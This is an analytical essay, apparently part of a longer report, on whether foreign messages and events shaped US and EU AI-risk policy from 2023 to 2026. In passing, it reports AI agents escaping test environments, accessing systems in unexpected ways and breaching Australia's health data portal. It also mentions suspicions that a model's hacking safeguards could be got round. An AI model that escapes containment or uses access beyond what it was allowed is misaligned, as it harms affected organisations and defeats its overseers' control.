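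The institute quickly lost its name and its international purpose but kept its testing work. Lutnick could make these changes with a press statement because no law had created the institute. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

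By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House had also asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A longer Spanish version of the Associated Press story, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems.

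The story about reporting to the White House rests on two anonymous former officials, and some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. But Britain and the United States announced their institutes within a week of each other, and the two now differ enormously in resources because domestic politics decided what each government did with the idea.

### The race with China

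China's progress in AI has affected the American debate far more than any summit. The usual argument is that regulation would slow American companies, that Chinese companies would not wait, and that the country with the most capable AI would gain power the other could never win back. Bauschard's doubts about the last step, described earlier, have had little effect on how often politicians make the argument.

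Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May, discussing a pause in AI development with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he asked what would happen if China did not pause too, and worried that Americans might end up subject to Chinese-controlled AI. That month Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing on winning the AI race and argued there that European-style rules were the wrong way to beat China.

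The argument soon failed in the Senate. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back against China. But many Republican governors and legislators objected because the ban would have blocked state laws their own parties had passed, including protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators still worried about China, but they cared more about keeping laws their own states wanted.

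Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). The order's opening passage gives the race with America's adversaries as the reason. In June 2026 he signed another order, on the security of advanced AI. Under it, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order rules out compulsory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That same month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

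Trump often says that the United States is far ahead. In September he told reporters that he wouldn't cooperate with China on the technology because the country was "leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A large lead could equally be a reason to use some of it for safety, as Amodei proposed. Anyone who says the lead is large but that the country can't slow down needs a further reason, and Trump's seems to be that he wants to keep the whole lead.

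### Other uses of the same rivalry

Legislators who distrust the AI companies also cite China as a reason to restrict what those companies may sell. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a clause that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped the clause in December, the same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

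The idea returned a year later with more support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Republican committee chairman released licensing records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. American intelligence officials also suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an accusation China's foreign ministry called a smear. Legislators of both parties began trying to attach chip controls to the next defence bill, and one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported adding some restrictions.

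Rivalry with China can also help lawmakers argue for testing American models. On 18 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced two bills. One would keep Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, off government devices. The other, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. Gottheimer presents the reviews as a matter of national security, so opponents will find it harder to say that he is helping Beijing.

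Others conclude that Washington should talk to Beijing. Sam Altman of OpenAI told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Talking to Beijing follows from the race argument at least as naturally as deregulation does. If the trouble with American rules is that China would not have them, one remedy is to get China to accept the same rules.

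### Backlash or competition?

Putnam's negative reverberation starts with a message from abroad, but the race argument does not depend on one. Even if Xi had never mentioned AI safety, Chinese companies would still be building models, and Vance could still have asked what happens if only one country pauses. Most of China's effect on the American debate therefore comes from competition rather than negative reverberation.

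A reliable Chinese promise to accept the same limits should win over some Americans if they resist AI rules because of competition with China, but put them off if they resist because the idea looks Chinese. Foreign officials and scientists would want to know which is true before speaking publicly.

Trump's remarks contain some of each, but mostly the first. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November he said that "China has no guardrails", which suggests that he would object less to American guardrails if China had them (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). He was wrong about Chinese law, which requires tests and registration for most public AI services, although those rules mainly concern content. Douthat, the interviewer, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law, but did not mention that a leader with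 such power could also carry out his side of an agreement.

In September he had called fears about AI "a hoax" while speaking by telephone to Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He said critics were helping people who did not want AI to succeed, and that those people "could also be China". The charge is odd because Beijing also rejected a slowdown.

There is no sign that any legislator dropped a bill because Beijing praised it. But this has not really been tested, because Xi calls for cooperation and human control in general terms and has not endorsed any American bill.

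### Trump and Bessent, September to December 2026

Trump's position changed less in these months than the headlines suggested. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump about stricter rules. He replied, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that", but blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that would not happen, according to Mint's *AI to dominate Trump-Xi Jinping talks*. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) therefore described him as not opposed to some guardrails, two months before the remark that drew attention in November.

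The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On 24 September, before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Reuters' *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). Prosecutors act after somebody has broken a law, so they cannot easily prevent an accident, and they have little to enforce if Congress has not said what developers must do.

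On 26 September, as he left the White House, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to what he calls the hoaxes of global warming and Russian interference. Three days later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

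In the November interview Trump said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety and added, "I don't mind guardrails." But he said they must not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports. He also claimed to have told the head of a large AI company to prepare to go to prison, without saying which one. The offer to Democrats was new, but he had already set the condition about China and expressed faith in prosecutors.

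On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI is his abbreviation for super intelligence. A president can consistently accept rules from Congress and reject them from an international body. Taken literally, "anything to control" would cover both, but he was probably not choosing his words that carefully.

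Bessent has been more consistent. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and would keep competing. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is compatible with his June remark about the biggest risk, though the two sound different. He thinks the United States should win the AI race while keeping communication open with China.

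Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which resembles Xi's earlier call at the White House for AI to stay "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*). The resemblance is weak evidence that Xi or the scientists' joint statements influenced Bessent, because the American defence department has required "human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012.

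On 3 December members of the administration met the companies to set dates for the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in this way that summer, and the wording is probably the best clue to what moved the administration.

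### The agents that got out

The Hugging Face attack and the similar incidents that followed are the strongest alternative to foreign influence as an explanation for nearly everything Washington did on AI risk after July. They were a shock shared by the US and other countries, and the companies and most of the warnings were American. Other laboratories reported similar incidents after OpenAI did, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

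Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

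The bill would probably not have covered the attack that made it famous. It covers an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test of an unreleased model. The sponsors may have written most of the text before the news broke, or written it in two days. Either way, the attack seems to have brought them attention more than it shaped the bill.

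Another bill, the FRONTIER Act by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, arrived the same day. It would require developers to publish information about their largest models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The bill came out of a draft that the two released on 4 June, seven weeks before the disclosure (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). So some legislators were working on catastrophic risk before the agents escaped.

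Neither the shock nor the earlier work had produced a law by early December. Eleven bills from the same draft package cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Even the voluntary testing framework from Trump's June order, which the White House finished in August, was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

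Company heads also pressed for action in September, but Trump turned down their main request, a slower pace. Amodei and Altman had promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, and two weeks later the accord included outside auditors. Auditors who check a company's controls have a much narrower job than evaluators with an employee's access. Still, the companies had already offered most of what Trump asked them to agree to, which probably explains why they signed.

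The appeals may have affected Congress more. In November Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. The companies' employees had raised this danger in July, though they had not asked for these particular rules.

The midterm elections of 3 November came too late to explain the accord, the task force or the incident channel, but they may explain Trump's friendlier tone five days later. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That answer covered different worries, since someone angry about a data centre's electricity use and someone afraid of losing control of AI would both have said yes.

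Giella adds another cause, a series of failures that disrupted email, banking and air travel in November. Clayton said investigators had found no cyberattack or operation by a foreign state. The failures still made people more nervous about depending on software.

### Hinton, Australia and Xi

Geoffrey Hinton, who is British and Canadian, has taken his warnings to members of Congress. In November 2025 he also spoke publicly about AI with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in Washington. Sanders later became one of the sponsors of the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require companies to get a permit for advanced AI from a new federal department, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

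The order of events fits, and Hinton, who is known to have spread the message, met Sanders, who used it. But Sanders already had reasons of his own. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports a recent speech in which he complained that AI threatens jobs and gives a handful of companies too much power. He has made similar complaints about other industries for decades. Hinton may have added the danger of extinction to this argument, so his influence on one senator is plausible. It is doubtful whether that influence counts as foreign, since Hinton worked for Google for ten years and Americans listen to him because he helped to invent the technology, wherever he lives.

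Australia had a more direct grievance. According to VOA, its government said that an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal, and it opened an inquiry into the company. On Putnam's reasoning, this should carry weight in Washington because Australia is a close ally, suffered the breach itself, and cannot plausibly be accused of wanting China to win. The inquiry could also reveal facts that no federal law yet requires OpenAI to tell Congress.

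So far, influence from abroad has had little visible effect on American policy. Giella and Broadband Breakfast trace the American bills to Hugging Face. The breach also did not stop Australia and the United States from working together on AI. On 15 November Australia joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The inquiry may have more effect on OpenAI, which wants to do business in Australia, than on legislators. In Knopf's terms, this would be a cross-level contact.

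Xi took his proposals to Trump in person. In July 2026 Xi called in Shanghai for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September and November he asked Trump to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Trump refused shared rules each time. On the morning of the September summit he announced that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", hours before Xi spoke publicly about the duty to manage it.

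The incident channel that Trump did accept had come from his own side. Bessent spoke about it before the September summit, when China's response was still unclear (NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*). A hotline could not work unless Xi was willing to talk, but he does not seem to have changed what Washington wanted.

### How far Washington moved

| Change | Grade | Evidence of foreign influence |
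|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Institutions | Plausible for its name and date; domestic plans explain its work better |
| New name and tasks for the institute, 2025 | Language and institutions | Other causes fit better, chiefly the change of president |
| Accord with six companies, September 2026 | Language, on the companies' part | Other causes fit better, chiefly the agent incidents and the companies' own offers |
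| Proposal of an incident channel, September 2026 | Negotiating position | Other causes fit better, chiefly the agent incidents |
| Trump's openness to guardrails, November 2026 | Language | Other causes fit better, chiefly the midterms |
| Rule on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Binding rules | A reaction to Chinese competition, not to any foreign message |

The only binding rule in the table limits what China can buy. No federal law yet limits what American companies may build, although the new Congress may try to pass one. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

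The race with China matters most to those Republicans. Moran, Lawler and Kennedy have each backed a bill that would bind American developers, so concern about the race does not decide every Republican vote. The others would probably be swayed less by another warning from foreign scientists than by evidence that Chinese companies must stop any of their models that become dangerous. Beijing could supply that evidence with a public rule on loss of control, without commenting on American law.

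## Has influence from abroad moved Brussels?

The European Union (EU) has a binding law on the companies that build the most capable AI models, while the United States still has no federal equivalent. People outside Europe have tried to change the EU law in opposite directions. Scientists and campaigners, many of them in North America, wanted it to deal with systems that might escape human control. The American government and many American companies wanted it to be lighter or to start later. Both sides had European allies who would have pushed the same way without help from abroad, so foreign influence is easy to overrate.

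An EU law also involves several bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments sit, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. Officials and technical committees add much of the detail later.

### Twelve members of Parliament answer the pause letter

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI rather than models. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, would be classed as "high-risk" and subject to strict rules, but the draft set few requirements for companies that make general-purpose models.

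On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The twelve came from five party groups, from the Greens to the national conservatives, and included both rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. They shared some of the campaigners' concerns but disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements". They promised to add rules for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many purposes, but did not endorse the pause. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, and Joe Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI.

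Few claims of foreign influence are this well documented. The pause letter came first, and the members writing Parliament's version of the law named it. But they had probably already decided on new rules. In December 2022 the Council had agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI, and in mid-March 2023, about a week before the pause letter, the two rapporteurs had circulated draft duties for developers of such AI. ChatGPT had alarmed legislators by then.

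The members were also hearing from other foreigners. Before the members wrote, a group of prominent AI experts had called on the EU to widen its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The AI Now Institute in New York had helped to organise that appeal, and its authors cared more about present harms such as bias than about losing control of future systems. The pause letter probably gave the members a good moment to announce their rules, but there is much less reason to think it gave them the idea.

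An international summit on AI did take place in 2023, at Bletchley, but Rishi Sunak held it for his own reason, which was to make Britain a centre of work on AI safety.

### How the duties survived

Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, included duties for the makers of foundation models. The strongest resistance at this stage came from inside the EU. In November the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct that the companies would write themselves. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building foundation models, and a former French minister for digital affairs was advising Mistral.

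Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

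The wording of the act is better evidence of influence from abroad than the members' letter. Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble, lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase is in the Bletchley declaration, which the EU had signed with 28 countries five weeks before the December deal. Much of the rest of the list, including models that copy themselves, matches a code of conduct that the G7 had published in late October. Alarm about ChatGPT alone would not have produced this wording. However, EU officials had helped negotiate both texts, so they were partly the EU's own. The preamble also creates no duties, though courts and regulators use it to interpret those in the law.

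### Outside experts and the Code of Practice

The act does not explain how a company should test a model, or when a risk is too high. The Commission left this to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand organisations and individuals took part. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the developers the code would apply to made up only 5 percent of participants.

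Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce the most serious risks. He was finishing the first International AI Safety Report at the same time, and Daniel Privitera, one of the report's lead writers, was a vice-chair of the group. Several of the other experts worked at British or American universities.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four dangers, all of which Bengio's report covers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

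Foreign scientists rarely get to draft another jurisdiction's rules, so this is the most direct route any of them has had into a government's policy on AI risk. But the Commission picked them, presumably knowing what they thought, and Recital 110 had already named most of the same dangers. The experts also drafted as a group, so outsiders can't tell which measures Bengio was responsible for.

By the third draft, of March 2025, assessing other risks, such as discrimination, had become optional for companies. Fortune (2025) reported that month that legislators who had shaped the act were worried the EU was weakening it under lobbying from American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. They may have been right about the lobbying, but a scientist who feared losing control of AI might have drawn up the same short list of mandatory risks without any lobbying.

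### Washington's letter of April 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance told his hosts that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Two months later, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, telling them not to adopt the EU's code of practice for AI models in its current form, as Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed receiving the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The mission called the code "excessively burdensome" and objected that several parts of it had no basis in the AI Act.

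The letter went to national governments as well as the Commission, which was a sensible way to look for what Putnam calls silent allies, since three of the largest member states had tried to get rid of binding duties in 2023. American companies and their lobbyists had already made many of the same complaints, so the letter added a government's backing rather than new arguments.

The Commission said it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. But the code appeared ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May 2025. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, though publishers and companies were also unhappy with the draft. The duties the code covers took effect on 2 August, the date set in the act.

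Even the American companies mostly did not follow their government's lead. An official in the Commission's AI Office said that their attitude did not seem to have changed with the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had reason to sound calm, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all later signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

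In public, Europeans have cited American pressure mainly as a reason to stand firm. The legislators in the Fortune report did so, and in autumn 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did much the same. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes, she acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation, promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security anyway, and argued that good rules create the trust that innovation depends on. Such backlash is a mild form of negative reverberation. It also makes American influence harder to detect in the public record, because an official who did give way to Washington would probably give another reason for the decision.

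### The liability proposal

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive is one possible example. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove their case in court. It announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris.

Despite the timing, Vance's speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, because a work programme takes too long to write. Officials may, however, have anticipated the new administration's wishes. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated this in October 2026 and blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". The Commission has an interest in blaming the governments, but its explanation fits the dates,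 since the proposal had been pending for more than two years when Trump took office in January 2025.

The withdrawal still has drawbacks. Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs who answered the pause letter, points out that a fine under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

### Why the high-risk rules start late

The duties for high-risk uses were to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. Systems for recruitment, credit checks, border control and similar purposes now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates, so companies should not count on another extension.

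The United States was pressing the EU hard over its digital laws while the Commission prepared this change. In August 2025 the US and the EU promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. On 24 November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, openly linked the two issues, saying in Brussels that the United States could help with tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU took a more balanced approach to its digital rules. But he was talking mainly about the laws on online platforms and digital markets, and the Commission had already proposed the omnibus five days earlier.

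European demands for lighter regulation predated Trump's election. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy regulation was holding European technology firms back. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission immediately ruled that out, then proposed a delay of its own in November.

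Legislators also had practical reasons for postponing the duties. According to the recitals of the omnibus, the technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the act. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before the standards were finished.

As Schoppa did for Japan, it helps to compare American demands with one another. In its letter, Washington had attacked the code for general-purpose models, which mainly concerns American developers, but the dates for the duties behind that code did not change. The Commission instead delayed rules that European banks, hospitals and machine makers would also have to follow, and those firms had lobbied for the delay. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect the Commission to have delayed the duties for general-purpose models and kept the other rules on schedule.

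American companies gained from the omnibus. Those that sell recruitment software got the same extra time as everyone else, and providers of generative AI already on the market got until December 2026 to mark its output as artificial. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, accuses the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. The best evidence that the American government played a role is a *Financial Times* report from November 2025, in which an unnamed senior EU official said Brussels had been talking to the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act. American influence on the delay is possible, but standards and European lobbying explain it better.

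### Under three weeks without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, officials suspected that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic disputed this. The company had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Euronews reported in *US lifts export controls on powerful AI models* (2026) that the US had lifted the controls by the start of July.

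Washington had justified the order on security grounds, but Europeans saw it as a show of power. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be cut off overnight. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these and other reactions, most of them calls to invest in European AI.

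Regnier, again speaking for the Commission, warned that such measures must not discriminate against partners. He called the episode "a further illustration" of the need for technological sovereignty. The Commission had already presented a package of proposals on sovereignty at the beginning of the month. A group of researchers had also just published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of a continent that falls behind in AI. It projected an American restriction of this kind for 2029, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *The AI sovereignty problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*.

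The following Tuesday, members of the European Parliament from several camps demanded faster work on European chips, cloud services and AI. They disagreed on how to achieve it, and each camp used the event to argue for policies it already supported. Some wanted deregulation, while others wanted stricter rules, public investment and a digital tax, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic-stopp ett ”akut problem” för EU*.

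Researchers were also divided, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment" of joint investment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match models like these. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

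The suspension stayed in the debate. In July the Commission conceded in a cybersecurity plan that the most advanced capabilities mostly come from outside the EU, and that opaque processes often determine who may use them. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) discusses the plan. On 30 November von der Leyen cited the June restriction and a Chinese proposal from October to control exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (TRT Haber, *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*). She warned that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would leave its progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's English report, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

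All this concerned who controls AI and hardly touched on how dangerous it is. The suspension probably made European leaders more willing to pay for computing power, but it has had no visible effect on the duties in the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The suspension may have made it harder for the Commission to restrict access, because people in Brussels have known since June how European customers react when a leading model disappears.

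### Von der Leyen borrows a phrase

On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei published his essay, von der Leyen told Parliament that Europe should "pace the frontier". She said that the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on models that improve themselves, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) also quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

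This case passes every test for influence on language. The message came first, its route is obvious, and the Commission president used it as her argument. She also mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Those incidents could explain her worry, but not her choice of phrase. She had also borrowed words from abroad in September 2023, when she read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction to Parliament.

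Von der Leyen made the modest practical proposal that the EU invite AI laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Uuk, whose employer campaigns for stricter rules, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked red lines and independent evaluation of the strongest systems.

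Alexandra Geese, a German Green, was more critical of Amodei's essay, telling Parliament in October that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". She wanted more regulation than he had proposed, so she was rejecting him and much of the AI industry, but not his warning. In the same debate, two signatories of the 2023 letter called for much more than a summit. Sergey Lagodinsky asked for an "AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China, and Axel Voss asked for inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind.

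Mistral regards the American calls for a slowdown as a tactic to consolidate the American lead and urged Europe to speed up instead, according to Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*. Chinese experts had drawn the same conclusion in September. Mistral had resisted binding duties since 2023 and would profit if Europeans bought European models, so the essay gave it a new argument for a position it already held rather than causing negative reverberation.

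### Two guests in Dublin

On 13 November the leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit discussion devoted to AI, in Dublin. They invited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who wanted Europe to go faster, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI.

The leaders' remarks afterwards sounded closer to Mensch's views. In Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA, décisif pour les décennies* (2026), von der Leyen wants to "accelerate" the use of AI and find at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, and President Emmanuel Macron says there is no time to lose. António Costa, who chairs these summits, called for pursuing the opportunities while controlling the risks. Most of these leaders held such views before they arrived, so their remarks are weak evidence of how persuasive either guest was.

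Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU arrangement to respond to serious AI incidents. Nothing connects that proposal to Hinton. The summer's escapes by American AI agents are the more likely cause, since a small country with many digital public services has reason to worry about them.

According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, Costa argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act allows it to help shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to do so. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The EU has also backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

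### How far Brussels moved

| Change | Grade | Evidence of foreign influence |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, agreed in 2023 | Binding rules | Shown for the dangers that Recital 110 lists; European drafts explain the duties themselves better |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Institutions, since it tells regulators what to look for | Shown, though the Commission chose the foreign experts |
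| Withdrawal of the liability proposal, 2025 | Binding rules, by their absence | Other causes fit better, chiefly reluctant governments |
| Delay of the high-risk duties, 2026 | Binding rules | Other causes fit better, chiefly late standards and European lobbying |
| Call to "pace the frontier", September 2026 | Language | Shown |
| More urgent plans for European AI after June 2026 | Language so far | Plausible; the plans came before the suspension |
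| Support for an international monitoring body, 2026 | Negotiating position | Plausible, since Norway is outside the EU, but the agent incidents explain it at least as well |

American influence may still show up in enforcement, where it is harder to see than in legislation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Critics already complain that it enforces the act slowly and with too few staff. If it finds a breach and lets the matter drop, the French company Mistral will be a useful comparison, because the general-purpose duties apply to it too. Leniency towards only the American companies would be hard to explain without pressure from Washington, whereas leniency towards every company would suggest European worries about competitiveness.
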